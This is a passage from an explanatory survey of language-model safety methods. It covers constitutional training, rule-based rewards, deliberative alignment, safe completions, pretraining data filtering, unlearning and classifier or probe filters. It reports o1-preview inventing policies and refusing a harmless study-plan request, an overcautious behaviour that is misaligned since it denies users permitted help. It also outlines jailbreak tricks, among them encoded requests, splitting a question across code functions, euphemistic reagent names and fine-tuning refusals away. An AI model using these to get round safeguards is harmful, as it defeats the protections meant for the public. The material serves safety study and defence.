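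Anthropic had already removed human raters from the harm side of training. The inputs to *Constitutional AI* (2022) are a set of prompts and a short list of principles in plain English, the "constitution". A model criticises and rewrites its own answers in the light of a principle, and the rewrites become supervised examples. A model then also compares pairs of answers by the principles, and those choices train a reward model in the usual way. The output is an assistant trained without any human labels for harm. Anthropic wanted it to explain its objections to a harmful request, because earlier training had produced evasive answers, and it wanted outsiders to be able to read the principles. (The company later used the same idea to train separate filters, its Constitutional Classifiers.)

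How much those principles settle is another matter. Mu and colleagues object that a guideline such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the model to decide what harmful means. Their alternative at OpenAI starts from a detailed policy that assigns each kind of request to a brief refusal, a gentler refusal (for example, one that acknowledges the distress of someone asking about self-harm) or full compliance. They break the policy into yes-or-no propositions about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgmental language". A grader model estimates the probability φᵢ that each proposition is true, and a weighted sum of these probabilities goes on top of the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness:

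R_total = R_helpful + Σᵢ wᵢ φᵢ

Take the burglary guide again, with invented weights of +2 for refusing, −1 for judgmental language and −3 for complying, and a grader that is always certain:

| Answer | Helpfulness score | Rule score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, polite refusal | 0.5 | +2 | 2.5 |
| Refusal with a scolding | 0.6 | +1 | 1.6 |
| Burglary guide | 2.0 | −3 | −1.0 |

The guide would rank first on helpfulness alone. To fit the weights, the researchers generated four answers of known quality to each of about 6,700 prompts and penalised every pair in which the better answer scored less than one point above the worse one. In the table, the polite refusal scores only 0.9 above the scolding one, so fitting would make the penalty for scolding a little larger. The fit takes minutes on a laptop. The human input to the rules consists of the policy itself and labels on 518 answers,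 which the researchers used to tune the grader's instructions.

They compared three large models. One had no safety data, one also had human safety ratings, and one used the rules. Researchers on the team, who could not see which model had written what, judged the answers:

| Training | Answers free of unsafe content | Harmless prompts answered | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
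| With human safety ratings | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, and the model trained with rules scores highest on it. The model with no safety training also scores higher than the one that never gave an unsafe answer, which is a reason to be wary of F1 as a measure of safety. On 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, Meta's Llama Guard 2 classifier flagged 14.3 percent of answers from the helpfulness-only model, 1.2 percent from the model trained with human ratings and 4.8 percent from the model trained with rules. Compared with human ratings, rule-based rewards greatly reduced needless refusals but led to some extra unsafe answers. Whether that is a good trade depends on what the unsafe answers contain.

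The human-rated model's caution may also come more from its data than from its raters. In a first run, it refused every harmless prompt in the test because the comparisons contained too few examples of bad refusals. The researchers fixed the data before the comparison in the table, but rules made the problem easier to avoid because researchers could use them to generate bad refusals on demand. The rules depend on a capable grader. Average accuracy on the propositions was 93.6 percent for the largest grader and 43.8 percent for the smallest, and models trained with smaller graders refused more harmless requests.

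### Teaching the rules to the model

In all these methods, the chat model never sees the policy and has to infer its rules from examples or scores. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to teach the policy's text directly to models that reason before they answer, starting with the company's o-series.

OpenAI starts with written safety specifications and prompts sorted by category. It first trains a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data. It then puts the relevant specification before each prompt, and the model writes out its reasoning and an answer. A judge model with access to the specification discards poor examples. OpenAI removes the specification from the remaining examples and fine-tunes the model on the prompts, reasoning and answers. It then applies reinforcement learning, with the same judge supplying rewards. The resulting model recalls the relevant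 policy as it reasons. The method closely resembles Llama 2's context distillation, but it uses several pages of policy where Meta used a sentence about being responsible, and it keeps the reasoning in the training data.

In one printed example, a user asks, in a simple letter-substitution code, how to take payments for a website so that the police cannot trace them. The encoded request contains no suspicious words, so a model that had learned only to react to such words would have nothing to react to. This model decodes the request, identifies the code as probably a trick, goes through the policy on helping with crime, and refuses.

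In its system card for o1, OpenAI (2024) compares the model with GPT-4o, an earlier one that answers without extended reasoning:

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult harmful requests: no unsafe answer | 71.3% | 92% |
| Toxic real conversations: no unsafe answer | 94.5% | 98% |
| Harmless prompts that sound dangerous: answered | 92.4% | 94% |
| Harmless prompts with images: answered | 48% | 96% |
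| Harmful prompts with images: no unsafe answer | 99% | 96% |

Both kinds of error were less frequent on text, while on images o1 was slightly less safe but much more useful. The two products differ in many ways besides their safety training, so the table can't isolate the effect of deliberative alignment. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) provides cleaner evidence that the training method matters. It compared ordinary fine-tuning, fine-tuning with reasoning and a preference-based method on three small open models, and found that the choice of method, as well as the safety data, determined how the model computes a refusal internally.

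Knowing that rules exist can also lead a model to invent them. OpenAI ran a monitor over 102,443 answers from o1-preview, an early version of o1, and the monitor flagged 91 in which the model had invented a policy and withheld information because of it. The system card reproduces a case in which a user wanted a study plan for a university application. The model reasoned that universities forbid AI help, compared it to doping, and refused. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) aims to reduce such rigidity by training models to reason from example cases as well as rules. It reports fewer needless refusals and better resistance to attacks.

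In *On Deliberative Alignment*, the blogger thezvi accepts that the method works for following a content policy but objects that training could entrench a mistake in the starting model. A model judges outputs during training, and people check the results only afterwards. The objection applies to any method that uses a model as a grader, including rule-based rewards. The human check is probably adequate for a policy on burglary guides, where people can recognise a bad answer, but it offers much less protection against a model that has learned to deceive its graders. thezvi also points out that the jailbreaks in OpenAI's tests predate models of this kind, so attackers had not yet had a chance to design any that target the reasoning itself.

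### Safe completions

OpenAI trained o3 with deliberative alignment, but the model could still go wrong depending on how a question was worded. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* reports giving o3 two versions of a question about setting off a firework compound from a distance. o3 supplied the full working details when the question read like an engineering exercise, but replied only that it couldn't help when asked for the same information in blunter words.

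Training a model to either refuse or comply makes its response depend on the user's intent, which is often unclear from the prompt for dual-use subjects, those with both legitimate and harmful applications. A virology student and someone planning an attack can send the same sentence, so policy writers limited to these two choices must either block the student or help the attacker. Safe-completion training instead bases the response on whether the answer would be dangerous in anyone's hands.

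OpenAI rewrote its policy on crime accordingly. The old test was whether the user sought instructions for wrongdoing, and the new one is whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to harm. A model may now give a broad overview of how car thieves work but not a usable procedure. It should still decline if the user says they intend to hurt someone, even when the information would otherwise be allowed.

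Supervised fine-tuning follows the deliberative alignment recipe, except that the model learns to choose among a direct answer, a safe completion and a refusal that suggests alternatives. The larger change is in reinforcement learning. One reward model scores safety s from 0 for a severe violation to 1 for full compliance with the policy, with minor violations in between. Another scores helpfulness h from 0 to 1, and gives credit both for doing the task and for offering a useful alternative or a well-reasoned refusal. The reward is their product:

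r = h × s

With invented scores for a dual-use question, the product works out as follows:

| Answer | h | s | h × s | h + s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full working details | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 1.0 |
| Overview with some details too many | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 1.4 |
| Overview and a pointer to proper training | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 1.6 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 1.1 |

Adding the helpfulness and safety scores would reward the dangerous answer almost as much as the bare refusal. Multiplying them means that no amount of helpfulness can make up for a severe violation and that a bare refusal gets a low reward, so the model does best by giving the most useful answer that stays within the policy.

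The researchers tested this by training two models that differed only in the type of safety training, with a set-up similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, and by comparing two products, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, with four answers to each. In the controlled pair, safe-completion training made answers to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same on harmless and malicious ones, apart from a small decline on malicious requests about crime. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by nine percentage points on dual-use prompts and ten on malicious ones, but those two models also differ in many other ways.

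On malicious prompts, the controlled safe-completion model also gained more than a point on a four-point helpfulness scale. Part of that gain is built into the scale, which gives a flat refusal the lowest mark and a refusal with safety advice or good alternatives a higher one. The human comparison is more convincing. Between three and five reviewers looked at each pair of answers to 2,000 prompts, without seeing OpenAI's policy or the models' names:

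| Comparison | Rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled: refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled: safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

(The helpfulness figures don't add up to 100 because reviewers could call a tie.)

The failures also became milder. On 620 prompts about biological risk, 14.7 percent of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7 percent of o3's. That share could also fall if a model produced more mild failures and just as many serious ones. The human ratings make this less likely as a general explanation, because the proportion of all answers that reviewers called plainly unsafe fell by a third in the controlled pair and by half between the products.

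Because the reward for safe completions judges one answer at a time, a user could collect permitted overviews over many conversations and combine them. The tests don't address this gap. Some researchers would also keep a firmer boundary on when to refuse. *ALTSTEER* (2026) preserves the refusal boundary and changes only what the model offers along with the refusal, such as an explanation or a safer alternative.

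### The rules in current use

OpenAI introduced safe completions in its products with GPT-5 in August 2025 and probably still uses them. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, from December 2025, describes the safety measures for GPT-5.2 as largely the same as those for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. Readers therefore have to consult the older cards to learn how OpenAI made GPT-5.2 safe, and have to guess what changed.

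OpenAI and Anthropic now publish their rules as separate documents. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec OpenAI's "formal framework for model behavior", and OpenAI revised the Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI intended an earlier version, presented in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, to cover every reason its models should refuse a request. The 2026 version of Anthropic's rules for Claude is still called a constitution.

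A published specification lets a reader tell whether a strange refusal is a policy or a mistake, which was impossible when the policy existed only as a pattern in raters' choices. But it doesn't fully describe the training. OpenAI's papers on deliberative alignment and safe completions refer to internal policies, with a separate specification for each category of harm, and the judge models apply those more detailed texts when they assign rewards. Two developers could publish the same principles and train quite different models, depending on how their graders apply a phrase like "materially lower the barrier".

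## Removing dangerous material from the training data

Pretraining data filtering keeps documents on a dangerous subject out of the training text. Refusal training and rewards come later and change how a model responds to a request, but they leave most of what it learned in pretraining in the weights.

### From a subject to a list of deletions

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) give the fullest public account of how to remove dangerous material from training data. Most of them worked at EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. They targeted knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. To avoid handling actual weapons information, they used a proxy, 24,453 scientific papers that experts had collected for a benchmark called WMDP. The papers cover subjects close to weapons work but are fairly harmless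 in themselves.

The filter first searched each document for keywords. To build the blocklist, a language model extracted scientific terms from 15,231 of the papers, and the team dropped those that were too common in general biology, leaving 6,178. Over 90 percent of documents contained too few of these terms to raise concern and went straight into the training data. A small language model, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, then estimated the probability that each remaining document belonged to the unwanted subject. The team removed documents that scored above a threshold and replaced them with other or repeated text, so that every model trained on the same amount of text. Building and running the filter took less than 1 percent of the computing needed to train the model.

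In the conference version of the paper, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) illustrate the filtering stages with three sentences. A sentence about Albert Camus contains no blocked term, so it stays in the training data. "Cover your cough to prevent spreading pathogens" contains a blocked term, so it goes to the classifier, which lets it through. A sentence that begins to list the steps for creating a pathogen also goes to the classifier, which rejects it.

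A lower threshold catches more dangerous documents but also removes more useful ones. The table below illustrates this with a million documents, 1,000 of them dangerous. The totals removed follow the shares that O'Brien and colleagues report for the last stage of pretraining, which used a lot of scientific text. The keyword list caught 98 percent of dangerous documents in their labelled test set. The number of dangerous documents and the catch rates for the two classifier settings, 96 and 80 percent, are invented for this example.

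| Filter | Documents removed | Dangerous ones missed | Harmless ones lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords only | 93,600 | 20 | 92,620 |
| Keywords, then classifier at 0.0105 | 49,600 | 40 | 48,640 |
| Keywords, then classifier at 0.5 | 20,200 | 200 | 19,400 |

At a threshold of 0.0105, the classifier rejects any document with more than about a 1 percent chance of being dangerous. Compared with a threshold of 0.5, this removes 160 more dangerous documents, along with about 180 harmless ones for each. Deleting every document that contains a blocked term, without using the classifier, removes another 20 dangerous documents, along with about 2,200 harmless ones for each. In all three rows, nearly everything removed is harmless because dangerous documents are so rare.

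Filtering can preserve more harmless knowledge if it removes smaller pieces of text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, hid individual tokens and kept the rest of each document, so an article on greenhouse farming would lose only its passage about *E. coli*. They tried to remove medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while preserving knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject. For the same loss of medical knowledge, filtering tokens damaged biology knowledge less than filtering whole documents.

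### What the filtered models knew

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch in two stages, first on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion higher-quality tokens. Their strong filter used only the keyword list and removed 8.42 percent of documents in the first stage and 9.36 percent in the second. Their weak filter was the same in the first stage but added the classifier in the second, where it removed 4.96 percent.

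They then tested the models on WMDP's multiple-choice biology questions. The test is easy to game, because always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent, while random guessing among four options should score 25. So they removed every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version that shows the model each option separately and counts the one to which it assigns the highest probability as its answer.

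| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Proxy biology, options scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU, a broad knowledge test | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

When the answer options were scored separately, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. The multiple-choice result is less impressive because the filtered models kept roughly half of the unfiltered model's lead over chance. Some of that is probably test-taking skill, but some knowledge may also have gotten through the filter. The filtered models kept their general ability. The weak filter's higher average comes almost entirely from one test, which involves guessing the last word of a passage, so it is poor evidence that filtering improves models.

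Anthropic published its own experiment in the same month. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, filtered out material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together and reported a 33 percent reduction in harmful capability. That figure is the drop in the model's small margin above chance on WMDP questions, where accuracy fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent and guessing would score 25. Tests of general knowledge, code and prose showed no significant drop, while the maths results were noisy.

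Chen and colleagues at Anthropic compared six methods of classifying documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from written instructions, was the most accurate on test documents but too expensive to run on a whole training set. They instead used it to recheck documents that a small fine-tuned classifier had flagged, and the resulting filter slightly *raised* the score of a model trained on the filtered data on weapons questions. They suspect that their test documents, which a model had written, did not look enough like real web pages. A developer that reports only its classifier's accuracy has therefore not shown that its filter works.

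Later experiments have mostly found that filtering has a larger effect on larger models. Rathi and Radford trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, a model trained with token filtering predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same trend from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. These models are small by current standards, and Anthropic called its own only "medium".

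Developers use filtering in products. In the model card for its August 2025 open-weight model, OpenAI says it filtered pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge" (quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025). O'Brien and colleagues found several developers that mentioned filtering but none that gave precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the effect. EleutherAI's Stella Biderman told Fortune that the big companies "could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it."

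Outside researchers have checked the effect of filtering on one released model, Evo 2, which works with DNA rather than language. Its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of the training data. Scale AI and its research partners found that the 7-billion-parameter version still did about as well on dangerous prediction tasks as models trained without a filter. The predictions were too weak to be of much use to an attacker, but the filter had apparently not made them weaker.

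### Why open weights raise the stakes

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can fine-tune its refusals away, so a developer has to consider what the model could do without them. Before releasing the weights of its Inkling models, the American AI company Thinking Machines trained versions of them to comply with harmful requests. The company's paper *A Safe Path to Open Weights* concludes that refusals are not a durable safeguard in an open-weight model. Thinking Machines released Inkling anyway because the altered versions gave no more help with weapons or hacking than other open models already did.

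Accidental loss matters too, because companies routinely fine-tune open models on their own documents. A training set of ordinary helpful answers does nothing to hold a refusal's opening words in place, which is probably part of the reason that such harmless training can undo safety measures. People who download a modified model often can't tell what has happened to it. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on the sharing site Hugging Face and found that their model cards rarely disclose in any standard way which other models shaped their safety behaviour. (The Future of Life Institute, which grades AI companies, has an indicator on protecting safeguards from fine-tuning.)

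Filtering held up better when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on Wikipedia articles. The filtered models' scores on dangerous biology didn't change, while a safeguard added after pretraining quickly stopped working.

O'Brien and colleagues also attacked the models with up to 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens from papers the filter was meant to exclude. The filtered models resisted the attack more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. The researchers acknowledge that this isn't very long, since anyone equipped to run a hundred steps can run a few thousand. The attack took around 10 hours of computing on a single high-end chip, compared with about 15,600 to train the model. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) put the cost of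 reversing the safeguard at under $100.

Data would be the main expense for an attacker trying to restore the filtered knowledge. The WMDP papers and questions cost over $200,000 to assemble, and a collection of genuinely dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. An attacker who already has good data faces a much lower barrier, as Maiwald and colleagues show with models that predict protein sequences. They removed viral proteins from the training data and found that the damage to performance on viruses grew with model size, up to 3 billion parameters. They then trained the models on the missing sequences, which come from a public database, and recovered the lost performance for at most about $80. Filtering therefore defends well against accidents and casual misuse, but only delays someone with a budget and the right documents.

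### Taking knowledge out afterwards

Unlearning aims for the same result without training a new model from scratch. The developer trains a finished model further to remove its knowledge of one subject. A common method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), pushes the model's internal activity on the unwanted subject towards a random pattern and keeps it steady on everything else. Circuit breaking is similar but pushes that activity away from its original direction. Developers can make either method harder to undo by simulating attacks during training, an approach called tamper-resistant training. O'Brien and colleagues tested one such combination, circuit breaking with latent adversarial training, in which the model learns to withstand deliberate disturbances to its internal activity. They left out a better-known method, TAR, because in earlier tests it had resisted fine-tuning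 poorly and damaged the model's other abilities.

Before any fine-tuning, unlearning methods such as circuit breaking are competitive with filtering the training data. Circuit breaking did better than filtering on O'Brien and colleagues' multiple-choice test, but worse when the options were scored separately. After fine-tuning, filtering holds up better, probably because unlearning mostly blocks access to knowledge the model still has.

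Studies differ on how large the difference is. Rathi and Radford counted the tokens of medical text needed to bring a model back to the level of an unfiltered one. Their largest models needed only 1.5 times as many tokens after document filtering as after RMU, but 13 times as many after token filtering. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) ran a similar test on models with about a billion parameters and added their own method. After every 50 steps of pretraining on filtered text, they took one step in reverse on the removed medical documents, which made the model worse at predicting them.

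| Method | Medical tokens needed to recover | Compared with document filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 1× |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 1.5× |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 2.2× |
| Document filtering with reverse steps | 2.09 million | 20× |

A factor of 20 is a big improvement, and it grew with model size. But 100,000 tokens is about the length of a novel, and even 2.09 million is around 0.01 percent of what these models saw in pretraining. Both figures are far below O'Brien and colleagues' 305 million, partly because the tests differ. A model gets better at predicting medical prose as soon as it learns the vocabulary, but it needs to know facts to answer exam questions. Calling a model "resistant to tampering" therefore means little unless the test is specified.

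O'Brien and colleagues also tried pretraining the model on false biology, expecting wrong beliefs to be harder to correct than gaps in knowledge. This didn't improve on filtering alone, and scores on dangerous biology rose in many tests. Their best results came from combining filtering with circuit breaking.

### Objections

O'Brien and colleagues tested how much it matters that a user can supply the missing information in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and put the relevant abstract in front of each one. The filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence worked against an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues argue that someone who can find the right document can read it without a model's help. That is reasonable when the information is in one paper, but less so when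 a model with web search can collect and combine dozens.

A second worry is that filtering removes useful science. The same virology helps people make vaccines and weapons, and an unchanged average on general tests can hide damage to closely related subjects. Rathi and Radford saw a slight loss in biology when they filtered out medical content token by token, and Glarou and Jaggi's models also got worse at biology questions under every method they tried. Chen and colleagues found that an overly aggressive filter mainly hurt chemistry and biology.

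When a model stays on a company's servers, the company could restore the knowledge for people who need it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving a filtered model access to a restricted database when it works for trusted users, which would turn its skill with supplied text into an advantage. Roland and colleagues pretrain a model so that text on virology or hacking mainly trains a small add-on module, which the developer can later switch off. With the module off, the model performs much like one trained on filtered data, and it resisted a modest amount of fine-tuning about as well. The developer could switch on the virology module only for vetted laboratories. An open-weight release would have to leave the module out, so researchers who rely on open models would still lack that knowledge.

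Thinking Machines raises the possibility that a capable model could work out the missing knowledge for itself, but questions whether it could always do so, because much of biology depends on particular experimental results that reasoning alone can't supply. The widening gap between filtered and unfiltered models is some evidence for this doubt, since a growing ability to infer the missing knowledge should narrow the gap. But models of 5 billion parameters don't reason very well, and a much larger one might behave differently. Tse and colleagues add that researchers don't yet know which training texts produce which abilities, so removing the obviously dangerous documents may not be enough.

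Rathi and Radford also tested whether a model can learn to refuse questions about a subject that was filtered out of its training data, by teaching their filtered models to refuse medical questions. The model trained with medical tokens removed refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary requests. The model trained with whole documents removed refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think token filtering helps because the model only has to distinguish familiar text from unfamiliar text. The drawback is that filtered models have trouble telling unfamiliar subjects apart, and theirs were poor at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease.

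Many harms, such as insulting someone or encouraging them to hurt themselves, don't depend on rare knowledge. Two earlier teams filtered toxic and other harmful text from their training data and found that, after safety training, their models were sometimes easier to attack than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues ran further tests on one team's models and found that filtering did not consistently make them more resistant to fine-tuning. They speculate that facts come from a small set of documents that a developer can delete, while tendencies such as rudeness or eagerness to comply can emerge from almost any text.

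## Filters that check prompts and answers

Safety training and data filtering shape a model before anyone uses it. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can also check each conversation as it happens.

### A request on its way through

When a nursing student asks how nerve agents stop a patient's breathing, the app first puts its system prompt in front of her question. The prompt adds little text for the model to process but can change its behaviour considerably. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 compares the model with no system prompt to the same model with the claude.ai system prompt, with the classifiers off in both cases. With the prompt, the share of harmful requests that got a harmful response fell from 5.3 to 0.5 percent under deliberately strict grading. Needless refusals rose from zero to 0.34 percent.

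An input classifier scores the user's question before the model starts to answer, which delays the first word. If the question passes, the model answers or refuses according to its training. An output classifier scores the answer as the model writes it and can stop it mid-sentence, but the user can still read whatever has already appeared on the screen. The developer can prevent this by holding text back until it has been checked, which makes the answer slower. Holding text back matters more for agents, whose output may be a command that a computer runs immediately. A probe, which is a tiny classifier that uses the chat model's internal activity, can also score the conversation with almost no extra computation.

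The conversation then goes into a log. Anthropic requires 30 days of storage by default for its Fable models. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, the stated purposes include catching new jailbreaks, detecting abuse spread over many requests, and reducing false alarms. Log review comes too late to stop the first harmful answer, but it can expose someone who splits a task into many innocent-looking questions, and the developer can then close the account.

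| Layer | What it works from | Delay and computing |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Text written in advance | Slightly longer input |
| Input classifier | The prompt and earlier turns | A second model runs before the answer starts |
| The chat model's own training | The whole conversation | Nothing beyond the answer itself |
| Output classifier | The answer so far, sometimes with the prompt | A second model runs alongside |
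| Probe | The chat model's internal activity | Close to none |
| Logs and account review | Many conversations | No delay, but storage, staff time and less privacy |

### From a written policy to a classifier

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic trains its filters from a "constitution", here a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. In their example for chemical weapons, the permitted list includes explaining high-school chemistry, and the restricted list includes purifying restricted chemicals. The lists become training data in four steps:

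1. A model without safety training writes requests in every category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model discards accidental refusals.
2. Models translate and paraphrase the examples or wrap them in known jailbreaks, keeping the meaning.
3. A model that has read descriptions of known jailbreaks invents new attacks, including long ones and ones that unfold over several turns.
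4. The researchers add harmless text collected from contractors and fine-tune a language model on the whole set.

The permitted list is essential for reducing false alarms because it supplies harmless examples that closely resemble harmful ones. When a new threat appears, the developer edits the lists and generates new data.

An output classifier has to judge unfinished text, so training compares its score after every token with the label of the complete text:

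L = λ · L_text + Σₜ BCE(y, pₜ)

Here y is 1 for a harmful text and 0 for a harmless one, and pₜ is the estimated probability, after t tokens, that the complete text is harmful. BCE, binary cross-entropy, is −log pₜ for harmful texts and −log(1 − pₜ) for harmless ones. L_text is the ordinary next-token loss, which keeps the classifier close to normal language modelling. During training, pₜ gradually becomes the highest score so far, because in use a single score above the threshold ends the answer.

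Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype with 183 active human attackers, who spent more than 3,000 hours on it and could earn up to $15,000 per jailbreak. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons with even half the detail of an unprotected model. One report seemed to, but only because a deployment error let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged the text. In a sample of the attacks, 14 percent succeeded against safety training alone, 2 percent with an input classifier added, and 0.5 percent with an output classifier as well. But the prototype also refused about 44 percent of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, which would make a product close to useless.

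The figures people usually quote come from a later version, which used smaller classifiers and covered only chemical weapons. It cut the success rate of automated attacks from 86 to 4.4 percent, raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased computing by 23.7 percent. The refusal figure is based on 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals. No human attackers tested this version in the paper, and a version with a broader policy refused about 1.74 percent of traffic. The paper therefore doesn't show that one system both withstood thousands of hours of human attack and added few refusals for ordinary users. Anthropic has since reported that a bug bounty programme found one universal jailbreak, a strategy that works on most questions in a subject.

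### Cheaper checks in stages

Further attacks exposed a weakness in checking prompts and answers separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who scattered a harmful question across the functions of a computer program and asked the model to reassemble it. Others had the model call dangerous reagents "food flavorings", so that the answer looked harmless without the prompt. Such tricks also make the model less capable. One cut Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science test from 74 percent to 49 percent, and another cut it to 32 percent. But an attacker may find a trick that reduces the model's capability less.

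Anthropic's remedy was an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with its prompt. It cost 50 percent more than the original pair, so the researchers then put a cheaper classifier in front of it. This screened everything and passed on about 10 percent of traffic. Since the cheap classifier cost about a third as much as the expensive one, the total was

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43

of the cost of running the expensive one on everything. In the final system a probe took over the screening and passed on 5.5 percent of traffic. A probe costs almost nothing, so the total fell to about 0.055, roughly an eighth of 0.43.

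| System | Computing, relative to first generation | High-risk jailbreaks found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then expensive one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. Testers found no universal jailbreak in the final system, but experts outside the bounty programme found some in the version that ran two classifiers in stages.

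The saving in computing is convincing, as Anthropic puts the final system's overhead at about 1 percent, but the gain in protection is less certain. At the first generation's rate, testers would be expected to find about 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts. If attempts are independent, they would still find one or none about 12 percent of the time by chance. The systems also guarded different chat models, and Anthropic changed the questions and the bounty terms.

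Anthropic also advertises an 87 percent drop in refusals, but that figure compares a refusal rate of 0.05 percent with the 0.38 percent in the 2025 paper. In the table's side-by-side comparison of the systems, refusals fell by only about a third, and the final system refused slightly more than the two before it.

### Guard models and probes

A guard model is a separate language model that classifies prompts and answers as safe or unsafe. Meta's *Llama Guard* (2023) was an influential early example, and Meta has released several successors, including Llama Guard 4 in 2025, which also handles images. Any company can download such a model and use it with whichever chat model it runs. The drawbacks are that a guard model can judge only the content of the conversation and has to process that conversation again.

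A probe avoids the repeated work. As the chat model processes each token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, written ψₜ. A linear probe multiplies them by learned weights w, adds a constant b and turns the result into a probability:

pₜ = σ(w · ψₜ + b)

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers of Google's Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

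Training the filter is difficult because each label covers a whole exchange, and most harmful exchanges begin harmlessly. The researchers first average the raw score (w · ψₜ + b) over 16 tokens so that one odd word can't trigger the filter. They then weight the loss at each position by the exponential of the averaged score. If three positions have averaged scores of −4, −4 and 2, the last gets 99.5 percent of the weight. When the exchange is harmful, its harmless opening therefore has little effect on training. When the exchange is harmless, nearly all the loss comes from the false alarm, which suits a filter that can end an answer with a single flag.

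On about 7,000 stored attack exchanges, the probe did almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small chat model, but it flagged more harmless science questions. Averaging the two scores worked better than using either alone, and better than combining two separate classifiers, because the probe's scores were less correlated with the classifier's.

Other studies agree on how little computation probes need but are more cautious about their reliability. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found that probes matched medium-sized language models at spotting conversations where a mistake could seriously hurt the user. The average score was above 0.91, where 1 means that every high-stakes conversation ranks above every ordinary one. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), from Google DeepMind, found that probes trained on short texts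 failed on long ones, and its remedies did not fully solve the problems with jailbreaks and multi-turn conversations. These results cast some doubt on Anthropic's argument that internal activity is much harder for an attacker to manipulate than the final output.

Computer security is especially difficult for probes because defenders and attackers do similar things. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) replaces the linear formula with a small recurrent network, which carries information forward from token to token, and trains it on long records of agents at work. The paper also points out that constant monitoring is practical only if the developer builds the probe into the software that runs the model. A probe depends on one model's activations, so an outside company can't add one to a chat model it reaches only through an API.

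### When harmful requests are rare

Even an accurate filter makes mostly false accusations if nearly everyone is innocent. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its filter catches 95 percent of those and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest:

- correct flags: 0.95 × 100 = 95
- false flags: 0.001 × 9,999,900 ≈ 10,000
- share of flags that are correct: 95 / 10,095 ≈ 0.9%

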